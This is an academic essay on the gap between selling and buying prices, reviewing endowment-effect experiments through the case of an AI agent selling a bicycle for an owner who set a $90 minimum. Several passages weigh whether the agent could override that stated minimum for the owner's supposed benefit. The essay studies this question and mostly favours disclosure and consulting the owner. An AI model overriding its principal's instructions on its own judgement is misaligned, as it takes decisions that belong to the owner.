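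Sunstein and Thaler suggest that people make bad choices because they lack complete attention, information, intelligence or self-control. Infante and colleagues test this idea with a thought experiment about a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows everything about what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may or may not settle which is better for him, because nothing guarantees that there is a correct way to weigh health against pleasure. If they don't settle it, he has no overall preference, but he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by acting on that feeling. Removing all of Joe's limitations may therefore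 leave his choices as dependent on the counter as before.

The owner could be in the same position. Suppose she knows what a replacement would cost, how often she will ride and what else she could do with the money. These facts might make it clear that $30 is too little and $100 is enough, but leave open whether $70 is. If she then feels reluctant to sell the bicycle for $70, she isn't making a mistake by acting on that feeling.

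The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends purification more carefully. He takes a preference to be a person's judgement about which option is better, once she has considered everything she thinks relevant. Someone who judges this way can't consistently hold that the bicycle is worth more than $70 to her when she is a seller and less when she is a chooser. Infante and colleagues accept this but reply that she may not have reached any such judgement about the bicycle and $70. Hausman himself doesn't claim that sound reasoning always produces one.

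They do accept that some choices are plain mistakes. Many households pay more for electricity than a rival supplier would charge for the same product, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. An agent could make the same assumption if its principal was about to accept the lower of two otherwise identical offers. There is no such objective ranking between keeping a bicycle and selling it.

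Defenders of correction can keep the method without claiming that people have true preferences. Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that the existence of such preferences is controversial, and they present their assumptions as the best available when someone has to decide on poor data. Sugden develops this into what he calls regularisation. The decision-maker chooses a model of how people behave, a standard of consistency that he is prepared to defend, and a rule for getting from one to the other. The decision-maker claims only that the resulting ranking is consistent and reasonably close to what people chose.

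Sugden is mainly concerned with public health care, but he thinks regularisation might also suit specialists to whom people delegate complex or burdensome decisions. His example is a financial adviser who uses a client's answers to a risk questionnaire to build a consistent investment plan. An AI negotiating agent could reasonably count as one of these specialists. Without claiming that the owner really values the bicycle at $60, it would have to tell her openly that it sells by a rule that ignores who owns what, and she would be free to reject that rule.

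The owner of a bicycle might well reject a correction to her price. Sugden thinks that private citizens, unlike public officials, are entitled not to care whether their decisions are consistent. Infante and colleagues add that citizens who know their choices depend on context may still want their agents to respect those choices. By agents they mean public decision-makers, but the owner could want the same from a software agent. These criticisms of correction therefore give some support to following her price.

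### Settle it with the principal

If the owner has no single underlying price, the questions may have helped produce the owner's answers. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic did the most to develop this idea that preferences are partly constructed. In 1971 they reported that many people who choose the safer of two bets still ask a higher selling price for the riskier one. This is hard to explain if people consult the same fixed value when they choose and when they set a price. It makes sense if they work out an answer when asked, and give more weight to whatever the question brings to mind.

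In an example from Sugden, a competition winner who fully understands her options can take €100 or an even chance of €250 or nothing. The gamble looks attractive if she thinks of both options as possible winnings, but it looks like an even chance of losing €100 if she thinks of that money as already hers. Sugden holds that neither way of thinking is correct, just as neither way of seeing a drawing that could be a vase or two faces is correct, so it would be a mistake to ask which of her two inclinations is her true preference.

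The thesis is compatible with firm preferences over a wide range. The owner would certainly sell for $500 and certainly not for $5. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer economists a way to keep what is firm in people's choices without inventing the rest. They describe a choice situation by two things, the set of options *X* and a condition *d*. The condition may affect what the person chooses, but the analyst treats it as irrelevant to what is good for her. Examples are a label that marks one option as the status quo, or an arbitrary number that she saw beforehand. The analyst then decides which situations to accept as evidence. Their criterion is this:

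*x* ranks above *y* if and only if, in every accepted situation where both are available, the person does not choose *y*.

A single accepted frame in which she would choose *y* is enough to block the ranking. It doesn't put *y* above *x* either, unless she never chooses *x*. For the bicycle, the criterion gives these results:

| Offer | Her choice as a seller | As a chooser | As a buyer | Ranking |
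|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | bicycle | bicycle | bicycle | keeping is better |
| $50 | bicycle | bicycle | money | none |
| $70 | bicycle | money | money | none |
| $95 | money | money | money | selling is better |

The undecided range runs from $40 to $90. Strictly speaking, the buyer's column doesn't belong in the table, because a buyer spends her own money and ends up with less cash than a seller, so the outcomes differ slightly. For sums this small, the difference hardly matters. Without that column, the range would be $60 to $90, which still includes the $70 offer.

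Bernheim and Rangel prove two things that make the criterion attractive for an agent. Its rankings never run in a circle, so nobody can lead the agent through a series of apparent improvements back to where it started. It also decides more cases than any other ranking that never overrules a choice the owner made in an accepted situation. An agent that ranked more options would eventually have to tell her that one of those choices was wrong.

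In practice, the agent's mandate would contain two numbers. The agent could accept $90 or more by itself, would refuse anything below $40, and would have to ask the owner about offers in between. Liu's benchmark uses mandates with this structure. But its simulated principal always has a definite limit, which it sometimes tightens partway through, and it approves every offer that meets the current limit. A real owner might have no definite limit when the agent asks about the $70 offer.

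Bernheim and Rangel's criterion doesn't itself require the agent to ask the bicycle's owner. They advise a planner to accept the ambiguity, and a planner could settle an undecided case by flipping a coin. The reason to ask the owner is that the bicycle is hers. When her past choices don't settle the matter, the agent has no better claim to decide it than she has. This is close to the legal argument for obedience, applied to a question she hasn't yet answered.

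Her reply also wouldn't reveal a ranking she already had. Suppose the agent shows her both the $90 and the $60 and asks which it should use. Bernheim and Rangel point out that a choice between one's own choices is just another choice situation. Adding it to the evidence can widen the undecided range but can't narrow it. The agent could give the new answer priority over the old ones, but it would need a reason, and asking her to choose which choices to trust would raise the same problem again.

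Someone who favours settling the matter with the principal can accept all this. Her reply counts because she is entitled to decide and is responding to a real offer, even if it measures her preferences no better than the $90 did. But the wording of the question then matters a great deal, since "Would you part with it for $70?" and "Would you rather have the bicycle or $70?" may get different answers.

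### Does this leave too much undecided?

Infante and colleagues call the criterion "rather unhelpful" in its basic form, and the bicycle example shows why. Most offers for a used bicycle that she values at $40, $60 or $90 will probably fall between $40 and $90. The agent would have to ask her about each of those, even though she hired it to save herself the trouble.

Asking who values the bicycle more doesn't break the tie either, because the answer can depend on who owns it. Hoffman and Spitzer describe a homeowner who lives beside a smoky smelter. The smelter would pay a certain sum for the right to pollute. The homeowner would want more than that to sell a right to clean air, but would pay less than that to buy one. So whoever holds the right at the start keeps it, and bargaining has no unique outcome that a court could use as a benchmark. Likewise, the owner won't sell her bicycle to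 the buyer for $70, but she wouldn't pay him $70 for it if he already owned it.

Bernheim and Rangel reply that an analyst needn't accept every frame. They would exclude suspect situations, in which a person misunderstands her options because she overlooks something, remembers badly, forecasts the consequences wrongly or has been slow to learn from experience. For example, someone chooses *x* when she hears the options described, and *y* when part of the description is in writing. If she had to read in a dark room, her choice of *x* is the better guide to what she wants. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which nobody takes as evidence that they want to be hit by a car. They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation and contradicted by choices made in sound ones.

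Some bicycle sales would fit this definition. Suppose the owner asks for $90 because she thinks a replacement would cost $150, but a nearby shop has the same model in the same condition for $65. She could sell hers for $70, buy the other and keep $5. Her $90 price rests on a false belief about her options. If that price is set aside, her remaining prices are $60 and $40, so selling at $70 ranks above keeping the bicycle. An agent bound by her instructions would still have to tell her about the shop before selling the bicycle.

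Excluding frames can also favour refusal. Her $60 and $40 are answers about situations she isn't in, and she may have given them carelessly. If the agent sets them aside, only the $90 remains, and it should refuse. An agent that started out undecided will therefore end up doing the same as one that corrects or one that follows, depending on which frames it excludes. Unlike those agents, it needs evidence of confusion before it discards any of her answers.

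Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with letting the majority of frames decide, as an agent might do here because two of her three prices are below $70. Anyone can add frames to one side by inventing small variations, and a person may think most clearly in an unusual frame.

Exclusion probably won't close the whole gap. The owner knows that she has a bicycle and what $70 will buy, and she can be loss averse without being wrong about either. Sugden notes that to call a choice mistaken, an analyst must recover the description of the options that the person had in mind, and then find another setting in which she acted on a correct description. This is feasible for a false belief about the price of a replacement, but much harder for a general reluctance to give things up.

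### Where the views disagree about facts

Part of the disagreement is about authority. No experiment can show whether an agent may go against its principal's instructions for her own good. But Hoffman and Spitzer argue that the consequences of the gap for law and policy depend on what causes it, and the same holds for agents. Several questions of fact would make one course or another more attractive:

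- Does the extra $30 come from confusion? If owners misunderstand how a sale works, or badly overestimate how much they will miss what they sell, there is a case for correction. If well-informed and experienced owners still ask for it, their stated price deserves more respect.
- Does the $90 apply when someone else does the selling? The legal scholars Jennifer Arlen and Stephan Tontrup trace much of the gap to the regret people expect to feel over their own trades, in which case handing the sale to an agent might lower the owner's price without any correction.
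- Does she settle on an answer when the agent asks? If she arrives at a price and stands by it, taking the offer back to her works well. If every new wording produces a new price, the agent's choice of words will decide the sale.
- Can the agent tell one owner from another? A correction that suits a loss-averse owner would shortchange one who asks for $90 simply because she likes her bicycle that much.

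## Is the gap between selling and buying prices a preference or a mistake?

Loss aversion could explain the extra $30 in the bicycle owner's selling price, but the extra $30 may or may not be a mistake, because she may be right or wrong about how much she will mind the loss. Economists and psychologists have proposed at least four other explanations. She may not understand how the sale works, she may be haggling out of habit, she may like the bicycle more because it is hers, or she may refuse to sell for less than she thinks such bicycles fetch. More than one of these can be true of the same person.

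### Practice before the mug

Kahneman and colleagues drew the price at random, which makes haggling pointless, but only people who understand the procedure will stop haggling. The rest may, out of habit, still ask for more when selling than they offer when buying, even if the lowest price they would accept is the same as the highest they would pay.

Plott and Zeiler, in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap, the "endowment effect," subject misconceptions* (2005), tried to control for every misunderstanding that earlier experimenters had worried about. Subjects answered anonymously, and the experimenter explained at length why it was in their interest to answer honestly when the price was random. The experimenter told buyers to find the most they would pay by starting at one cent and going up until they didn't care whether they ended up with the money or the item. Subjects also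 practised for real money by buying and selling lotteries over 14 rounds.

With these controls, the gap for mugs disappeared. In 2007, Plott and Zeiler raised similar doubts about experiments in which people seem reluctant to swap one object for another. If misunderstanding explained the whole gap, the owner's agent would only need to ask its question more clearly.

Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) ran a version of Plott and Zeiler's procedure with 100 people and also found no gap for mugs. But for lottery tickets, sellers still asked for more than buyers offered. Plott and Zeiler's lottery data, which their 2005 paper left out, showed the same gap. If the training removed the gap for mugs by correcting a general misunderstanding, it should have removed the gap for lottery tickets too.

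Plott and Zeiler (2010), in *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory*, replied that the lotteries were only practice and that the answers showed plenty of confusion. Some of the lotteries paid a fixed sum, such as 20 pence, so the only sensible prices were that sum or one 5-pence step from it. On average, 23% of Isoni and colleagues' subjects gave some other price, compared with 3.4% of Plott and Zeiler's.

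The larger lotteries with uncertain prizes produced a different pattern. In Isoni and colleagues' data, 7.3% of selling prices were at or above the top prize and 1.8% were at or below the bottom one. The shares for buying prices were 3.8% and 14.0%. Plott and Zeiler conjecture that the question changes people's beliefs about the odds, so that some sellers feel sure the ticket will win and some buyers feel sure it will lose. At least part of the lottery gap would then be a mistake that practice with the procedure doesn't correct. But these extreme answers made up only 9% of selling prices and 18% of buying prices, so they may not account for the whole gap.

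It is also unclear why the mug gap closed. Isoni and colleagues suggest that buyers may have spent more freely because they had just received cash for turning up, or that the procedure drew less attention to who was giving something up. Plott and Zeiler reply that acquiring and owning a thing may itself add value. If so, a procedure that plays down ownership could remove a real source of value along with the confusion. The result itself is also in doubt, because Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) failed to replicate it in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*. The large recent experiment in Bonn also found reluctance to trade.

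A real sale has no random draw for the owner to misunderstand, but an owner who enters $90 as her minimum may be giving an asking price that she expects to lower. The agent can explain that it will do the haggling and that entering a figure above her real minimum is likely to lose her sales. If she then says $65, most of the $30 gap between her selling and buying prices came from bargaining habit, and the agent has removed it without correcting how she values the item.

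### Sellers who refuse a bad deal

*A Reference Price Theory of the Endowment Effect* (Weaver and Frederick, 2012) uses Thaler's idea of transaction utility to offer a rival explanation of the gap. In this theory, a person has a value *v* for a good and a reference price *r*, which is usually what she thinks the good sells for. If *r* is above *v*, selling at *v* feels like a bad deal, so a seller asks for a price between the two. A buyer with the same *v* and *r* offers *v*, since paying less than the reference price doesn't feel like a bad deal. Most people value most products at less than the shop price, which is why they don't buy them. The gap therefore usually comes from sellers asking for more than *v*, even if they don't mind giving up the good.

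The theory predicts that the gap will shrink if the reference price falls to about *v*, even though the owners still own the good. Weaver and Frederick tested this with 125 people who priced a box of sweets and 155 who priced a mechanical pencil. They used a random price to reward honest answers. For the sweets, they truthfully told people either a cinema's price or a discount store's price. For the pencil, they changed the price sticker.

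| Good | Reference price | Average selling price | Average buying price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweets | $4.00 | $2.88 | $1.54 |
| Sweets | $1.49 | $1.58 | $1.20 |
| Pencil | $2.29 | $1.51 | $0.68 |
| Pencil | $0.79 | $0.82 | $0.92 |

At the lower reference prices, the differences between selling and buying prices were no longer statistically significant. Nearly all the change came from the sellers. Loss aversion about possessions does not explain this, because an owner who sells a pencil loses the same pencil whatever sticker is on it.

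An experiment with a lottery ticket also tested a reference price below *v*, the ticket's worth to the participant. The ticket had a one-in-three chance of paying $2.50, and 159 people priced it after reading a reminder of the likely $0 payout, the average payout of 83 cents or the $2.50 prize. Selling prices were about twice buying prices after the $0 and $2.50 reminders, and about equal to them after the 83-cent reminder. With the $0 reminder, the gap arose because buyers offered less than the ticket was worth to them.

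Another experiment varied how much people liked the good. Forty students priced two chocolate bars, one with coconut and one with chilli, that both had a $7.50 price tag. They would pay more for the coconut bar ($3.59) than for the chilli bar ($2.75), but would sell either for about the same price ($5.18 for coconut and $5.28 for chilli). If sellers set their prices by how painful it would be to give up a bar, they should have asked more for the one they liked better.

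One further test is harder to interpret. In it, 133 people had either highlighters or cable straps and could swap one for the other. When both packs carried their real prices of about $4, people's choices depended heavily on which pack they already had. With stickers of about $1, 49% swapped, close to the half expected if ownership had no effect. Weaver and Frederick argue that a high price tag makes owners demand more, whatever form the payment takes. But the other pack had a high price tag too, so it isn't clear why swapping would feel like a bad deal.

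People's own explanations fit the theory. In *A Better Explanation Of The Endowment Effect*, Simmons (2015) reports an online survey about imaginary sales. Of those who gave a higher selling price than buying price for the same good, 82.5% agreed with at least one reason about avoiding a bad deal, and 18.8% agreed with at least one about loss. He concedes that his design was much weaker than Weaver and Frederick's, and people don't always know why they chose a price.

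A more recent result also fits, though the study had a different purpose. Yamamoto and Navarro-Martinez (2022), in *The endowment effect in the future*, asked 200 people to imagine either owning or buying a framed poster that cost about €19 in shops. Payment would be immediate, but delivery could be delayed by a day, a month or a year. Buyers offered less the longer they had to wait, and the poster lost about 41% of its value to them over a year. Sellers asked for about $20 whatever the delay. A seller who hands over her poster in a year gets the money now and keeps the use of the poster until then, so her price should have fallen if it measured what she was giving up. Because it stayed close to the retail price, it looks more like an estimate of what posters sell for.

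On Weaver and Frederick's theory, the owner's buying price of $40 is the best guide to what the bicycle is worth to her. If she gives *v* and *r* equal weight, her $90 minimum means she thinks bicycles like hers sell for $140. If she learns that they actually sell for about $75, her minimum falls to $57.50, and she accepts the $70 offer without anyone overruling her. If they do sell for $140, refusing $70 is sensible and the agent should look for another buyer. She loses by refusing if $140 is the price of a new bicycle and no one will pay that much for hers.

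The theory doesn't easily explain her choice price of $60, since a chooser isn't selling anything on bad terms. The results from the 77 students in the mug experiment fit the theory well, because choosers and buyers named similar prices, but those from the 117 students fit it less well. Weaver and Frederick accept that the theory can't explain everything, and cite an experiment by Michal Strahilevitz and George Loewenstein in which people who had owned a mug for 20 minutes asked more for it than people who had just received one. Those who had lost a mug also offered more to get it back. The market price of mugs was the same for all these people, so the differences probably came from their attachment to the mug.

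### What experience teaches

In 2002, List examined more than 350 decisions at a real marketplace. People with a lot of trading experience behaved largely as standard theory predicts, and ordinary economics could explain any remaining gap between their selling and buying prices. He later found that experience trading sports cards and collectors' pins made people less reluctant to trade.

The smaller gap among experienced traders may not show that the gap is a beginner's mistake. Experienced traders often buy things in order to sell them, and a model based on expectations predicts no gap for such goods, however clearly the trader thinks. People who hate parting with their cards may also be less likely to become dealers. If the gap does come from inexperience, an agent could treat the experienced trader's price as the one the owner would name if she had learned more, because Bernheim and Rangel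 would accept slow learning as a reason to discount a choice.

Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, raise another possibility. In a repeated market, people see the price after each round, and their bids may drift towards it. Buying and selling prices then converge on the market price without anyone having learned what the good is worth to them. An agent that has sold thousands of bicycles can estimate their market price well, but it can't infer from those sales how much one owner would miss hers.

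Weaver and Frederick describe a 2011 study in which the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania, could swap biscuits and lighters. Those in a village that tourists often visited were more reluctant to swap than those who lived far from any market. If everyone began with the endowment effect and markets removed it, the isolated group should have been more reluctant. Weaver and Frederick suggest that the isolated Hadza had no going rate in mind that could make a swap look bad, while List's traders had learned when to ignore such a rate. This explanation reconciles the two findings, but Weaver and Frederick proposed it after seeing both.

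### Owning without losing

Someone who buys a second copy of an item she owns keeps the first. If she values the copy as highly as a seller values the original, something other than the fear of losing the item must explain how ownership affects her price.

In *Is the Endowment Effect Due to Loss Aversion or Mere Ownership?*, Shu tested this with 90 students. Sellers had a mug and named the least they would take for it, an average of $4.26. Students without a mug valued one at $2.47. Students who had a mug and could get an identical second one valued the second at $4.52, although most people need a second mug less than a first. To check whether the appeal of a matching pair explained this, Shu asked a fourth group, who had no mugs, to price two together. They valued the mugs at only $2.22 each. Both groups of owners also rated the mug as more likeable than students without one did.

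In *Bad riddance or good rubbish?* (2009), Morewedge, Shu and colleagues conclude that ownership, not loss aversion, causes the endowment effect. They also had brokers trade mugs for other people. According to Big Think's summary, buyers' and sellers' brokers agreed on a price, but brokers on both sides traded at higher prices when they owned an identical mug themselves.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Shu's groups had only about 22 students each, and the owners in Loewenstein and Kahneman's pen experiment didn't rate their pens as more attractive than other people did. Simmons points out that the effect also appears when people only imagine being buyers or sellers, which is hard to explain by greater liking. He accepts that ownership may account for some of the effect.

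If ownership does make people like a thing more, it raises the consumption value *v* and doesn't change the loss aversion λ. An agent that corrected the owner's $90 by setting λ to 1 would then be correcting for loss aversion that isn't there. Her fondness for her bicycle makes riding it more enjoyable, and that benefit is real while it lasts. Once she has sold the bicycle, the fondness may fade, and $70 may come to seem a good price. The experiments don't show whether the agent should go by her tastes now or her tastes next month. But the students in Shu's experiment were as fond of the other mug as of their own, so an owner who can buy the same model again may be able to sell hers without giving up what she likes about it.

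### Does the loss hurt as much as people expect?

When an owner sets her price, she is partly predicting how she will feel once the thing is gone. Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues tested such predictions in two gambling studies, reported in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006). People expected a loss to affect them more than a gain of the same size, but when they gambled, their losses had less emotional impact than they had predicted. They had underestimated how readily they would explain a loss away and overestimated how much they would dwell on it. In a review, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) report that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss-averse their choices were.

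This is the most direct evidence that loss aversion can be a mistake. Suppose the owner asks $90 because λ is 2, η is 1 and *v* is $60, but the loss will bother her only 1.3 times as much as an equal gain would please her. A price based on her actual feelings would be 60 × 2.3/2, or $69. She would be slightly better off selling at $70, even after counting the regret she will actually feel.

But losing money in a gamble is different from parting with something one has used for years. People also care about more than their later moods. Someone who sells her late father's watch may soon explain the loss away and get over it, but she may still have had good reason to keep the watch.

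Non-owners make forecasting mistakes too. Yamamoto and Navarro-Martinez cite evidence that people don't foresee how attached they will become to something once they own it. Someone who gives the $60 choice price is imagining life without this bicycle, and she may underestimate how much she would come to like it. An agent that corrects $90 to $60 because people mispredict their feelings would replace one doubtful forecast with another.

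People may also not know what a thing is worth to them. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* reports laboratory markets in which the gap generally grew as people became less sure of an item's value or of the outcome. When the uncertainty was about value, an option to renegotiate the deal reduced the gap. This caution is sensible, because an owner who doesn't know whether she will cycle next summer can still sell her bicycle later if she keeps it, but usually can't get it back once she has sold it. Before doubting her $90 asking price, her agent could ask the buyer for a right to reverse the sale within a week. If she would sell for $70 on those terms, the other $20 was compensation for giving up the chance to change her mind.

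### Which goods?

Ericson and Fuster concluded in their review that loss aversion was still the leading explanation, though it might need more than one reference point. Later evidence doesn't establish a single cause. The mix of causes probably varies by type of good, as the size of the gap does. Weaver and Frederick report that in a 2002 update of Horowitz and McConnell's review, the ratio of selling to buying price was nearly 3 for ordinary market goods, compared with an average of about 7 for all goods. Goods that people don't normally buy and sell, such as clean air, raise the average.

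The argument that the gap is a mistake is strongest for goods that stand in for a known sum of money. Someone who refuses to sell a slip worth 20 pence for 30 pence has made a mistake by her own standards, and her agent can safely say so. The same is true of a gift card she could use as cash, or stock a shop bought to resell. Gaps are usually small or absent for these goods, so an unexpected one suggests that the principal has misread the question.

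For mass-produced goods that are easy to replace, the evidence also points mostly towards error, at least when the seller is wrong about the market. The sweets and pencils showed how much a selling price can depend on a number printed on a sticker. If a phone charger's owner refuses $10 because she doesn't know that the same charger now costs $8, her agent can tell her the current price and let her reconsider, without estimating her loss aversion. But holding out is good bargaining when the market price is higher than the offer and another buyer is likely.

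Keepsakes are at the other extreme. A wedding ring or a grandmother's letters may have no market price that matters to the owner, and they have no real substitute. By Hanemann's argument about such goods, a large gap needn't be an error. The laboratory results that suggest the gap is an error come from mugs, pencils and lottery tickets that people had usually owned for minutes, and attachment seems to grow with time. Weaver and Frederick say that their theory doesn't readily apply to goods without a market, and suggest that many people who name huge prices for environmental damage are protesting against a sale they find offensive. An owner who asks an absurd price for her letters may similarly mean that they aren't for sale. Selling them by mistake would be much worse than missing an offer, because the letters can't be replaced and another offer may come. An agent should treat the stated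 price of a keepsake as a preference unless the owner has got a plain fact wrong.

A homeowner's minimum selling price may reflect both a mistake and a preference, but none of these experiments involved homes, so any conclusion about them is an extrapolation. An owner may cling to what she paid. In one of Thaler's surveys, people who could no longer attend a hockey game asked more for their tickets if they had paid more for them. The owner's purchase price doesn't affect what the house can do for her now, so a minimum based on it may well be a mistake. But she may also want more than the market price because her friends live nearby or her children grew up there, and another house wouldn't give her those things. A landlord who owns the identical house next door doesn't have those reasons, so an agent shouldn't infer one owner's minimum from the other's.

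The bicycle could be like the phone charger or like the letters. If it is a common model she bought last year, and similar ones sell for $65, most of her extra $30 is probably a mistake about prices. If she rode it across a continent, a cheap replacement wouldn't be the same bicycle to her, and the agent has no good reason to think $90 is too much.

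## Does the gap survive when someone else does the trading?

In most of these experiments, people traded for themselves, but the bicycle's owner will have an agent negotiate with the buyer for her. The agent has never owned the bicycle, so if it is free to use its own judgement, it might value the bicycle much as a chooser would. The owner might also find it easier to part with the bicycle if someone else makes the sale. But neither helps if she fixes her minimum at $90 before the agent starts.

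### Choosing for a friend

Marshall, Knetsch and Sinden (1986), in *Agents' Evaluations and the Disparity in Measures of Economic Loss*, had students choose between a dollar and a lottery ticket. Some students held the ticket and could give it up for a dollar, while others could buy it for a dollar. Those who started with the ticket were significantly more likely to end up with it. When another group made the same choices for a friend, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Two more tests produced both results again, and the results with real money were consistent with the hypothetical answers.

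Two later studies had similar results. Arlen, Spitzer and Talley found no significant endowment effect among subjects placed in the kind of agency relationship common in firms. A further test suggested that people acting as agents think mainly about how much an item will sell for. In the three experiments in *Endowment Effect* (2018), people trading for others showed a smaller endowment effect than people trading for themselves.

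Someone who chooses for a friend may judge a ticket's worth without being swayed by ownership, but she may also fail to notice how much the ticket's owner minds giving it up. Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, found that owners and buyers both overestimate how similar the other side's valuation is to their own. In later work, they found that people who buy on someone else's behalf also misjudge what owners will demand, even when they earn money for guessing well. A buyer's agent that makes this mistake might offer a bicycle's owner $50, expect to settle at $60 and lose a bicycle that its principal would happily have bought for $90. Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2001), in *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange*, add that such misunderstandings can leave people feeling hostile and unfairly treated.

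People misjudge others' prices even when they are in the same position. In five studies reported in *Mispredicting Others' Valuations* (Kurt and Inman, 2013), owners underestimated the average price that other owners would ask, and buyers overestimated what other buyers would offer by more than 20%. Frederick (2012), in *Overestimating others' willingness to pay*, reports that the second error is widespread. Together, these errors could make the gap appear to close, because someone who guesses too low for an owner and too high for a buyer will produce two similar prices even if the real owner's and buyer's prices are still far apart. So a friend who tells the bicycle's owner that $65 would be a sensible minimum may be giving good advice or may have no idea what the bicycle means to her.

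### A coin, a ticket and 25 cents

A friend's wrong guess matters less if the owner makes the final decision. Arlen and Tontrup (2015), in *Does the Endowment Effect Justify Legal Intervention?*, gave each subject a ticket marked heads or tails. An experimenter tossed a coin and kept it covered. A ticket that matched the coin paid €8, so either kind was worth €4 on average. Subjects could earn 25 cents by swapping their ticket for the opposite one. Swapping didn't change their odds of winning, but about 70% of those who decided alone kept the ticket they had.

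Other subjects had an agent, another participant who decided first whether to swap. The agent earned €2 for choosing the swap and nothing for keeping the ticket, and the subjects knew this. Subjects could veto the swap and decide for themselves, but most accepted it. They had no reason to accept it out of kindness to the agent, because a veto didn't affect the agent's pay.

A third group could decide for themselves or delegate to an agent. Delegating added about ten minutes to a session that otherwise took about fifteen, and it didn't improve their odds. About half delegated anyway, and nearly all of them accepted the swap, whereas few of those who decided for themselves did. But people who were keener to swap may also have been keener to delegate, which would exaggerate the agent's apparent effect. A fairer comparison includes everyone who had the option to delegate. About half of them swapped,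 compared with about 30% of those without that option.

Subjects might have followed the agent because they thought it knew something they didn't. Arlen and Tontrup used a coin toss partly because nobody can be an expert on one. They also ran a control in which subjects learned that an agent had swapped someone else's ticket and then decided about their own. These subjects were no more willing to swap than those who decided without an agent. The agent's decision made a difference only when it applied to the subject's own ticket.

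### Who is responsible for the swap?

Arlen and Tontrup attribute the results to regret. People expect to feel worse if they swap away a ticket that then wins than if they keep one that loses, and for most people 25 cents isn't enough to make up for that. But they feel this regret only if they feel responsible for the decision. People tend to hold a person more responsible for what she does than for what she lets happen, and in a chain of decisions they put most of the responsibility on whoever acted last. Here the agent made the swap, and the subject just didn't stop it.

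On this theory, the reluctance to trade comes from having to make the decision and needn't reflect what the ticket is worth to its holder. She would want an agent because she could then collect the 25 cents with less regret. If owning the ticket had made it more valuable to her than the other one, she should have vetoed the swap.

A simple formula, which is only an illustration, shows what this could mean for the bicycle:

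lowest acceptable price = value of the bicycle + share of responsibility × cost of regret

Suppose the bicycle is worth $60 to the owner, and she would want another $30 to make up for the regret of selling it herself. If she decides alone, she bears all the responsibility and her minimum is $90. If she feels only a third of the responsibility when her agent sells it, her minimum falls to $70. She could then accept the buyer's offer without anyone correcting her price or overruling her.

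Kőszegi and Rabin's model, in which expectations set the reference point, could also explain, without appealing to regret, why most subjects let the swap stand. Subjects knew that the agents' pay depended on swapping, so they probably expected to lose their original tickets. Subjects' own ratings favour the regret theory. Those with an agent said they would feel less regret if they swapped and lost, and people who expected more regret were less likely to swap. But subjects gave these ratings after choosing, and some may have been justifying their choices.

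Arlen and Tontrup found a similar effect for voting, which also divides responsibility among several people. They conclude that the endowment effect rarely justifies legal intervention, because owners usually trade through institutions like these. Swaps of equivalent tickets for a small bonus are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

### Thinking about the buyer

Most laboratory studies reward sellers for naming the lowest price they would truly accept. In *Trading and Attentional Focus*, Tontrup (2019) argues that this inflates the gap by keeping sellers' attention on what they would give up. He put subjects in a market where, as in most real sales, sellers could earn more by asking for more than their minimum. The gap shrank to a fifth of its original size and was no longer statistically significant, even though sellers now had a reason to raise their asking prices. Neither loss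 aversion nor regret seemed to affect the trades any more. When Tontrup also gave subjects agents who traded on their instructions, the gap disappeared.

We can learn little about agents from the last step, because the gap was already indistinguishable from zero before he added them. The effect of strategic pricing is more impressive, but it is hard to reconcile with the first mug markets, where the gap was large even though sellers' prices also helped to set the market price. Perhaps each student there realised that one price among so many would hardly affect the market price.

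It is also unclear what prices in a strategic market measure. A seller who guesses what buyers will pay is choosing an asking price, which can differ from the least the seller would accept, or reservation price. The related paper *Does the Endowment Effect Prevail When Traders Act Strategically?* makes the same distinction and describes a trader's own valuation as only a reservation price. Asking prices and bids can therefore move closer together while sellers' reservation prices stay the same.

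A negotiating agent needs to know that minimum, so it has to ask the kind of question that Tontrup thinks exaggerates the gap. The bicycle owner's agent will bargain strategically, but only after she has told it her minimum is $90.

### Would software work as well?

Tontrup's agents followed instructions, like a negotiating agent with a mandate. The agents who swapped the coin-toss tickets had much more freedom, and those experiments provide most of the evidence that an agent can reduce an owner's reluctance to trade.

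The tickets were also unusually easy to give up, because subjects got an equivalent ticket and 25 cents in exchange. Since 25 cents is about 6% of a ticket's average value, the closest equivalent for the owner would be an offer to swap her bicycle for an identical one and about $4. At $70, she would be giving up her bicycle without getting another. The experiment shows that an agent can help people overcome a reluctance worth more than 25 cents on a €4 ticket, but not that it can remove a reluctance worth $30 on a $60 bicycle. Letting the swap stand also couldn't be a bad deal for the subjects, whereas selling at $70 might be one for the owner if the bicycle is really worth $90 to her.

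The agents' pay further weakens the comparison. Subjects knew that their agent had a financial incentive to swap and no limit to respect, so delegating was an indirect way of choosing to swap. An AI agent with a $90 minimum has much less to decide, because the owner has already ruled out $70. She may still feel responsible for any sale above her limit and, if regret follows responsibility, regret it.

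To copy the experiment more closely, the owner would have to let the agent accept $70 provisionally, while she kept the right to cancel within, say, an hour. This might help her overcome a reluctance she would rather not have. It might also lead her to accept a price too low for her, because she would have to act to stop the sale. An agent that follows its principal's instructions could use this arrangement only if she had agreed to it beforehand, and her agreement would mean little if she didn't know that people often let such provisional decisions stand.

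The regret theory also applies only if the owner feels that someone else is responsible. The agents in the experiment were people who could have kept the tickets. An owner might see software as a tool that carries out her own decision, especially if she chose the software and wrote its instructions. She might instead blame the company that made it, or regret having delegated. People also don't always want to hand over the decision. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), participants preferred an AI adviser to an AI delegate, although delegates increased the group's total gains.

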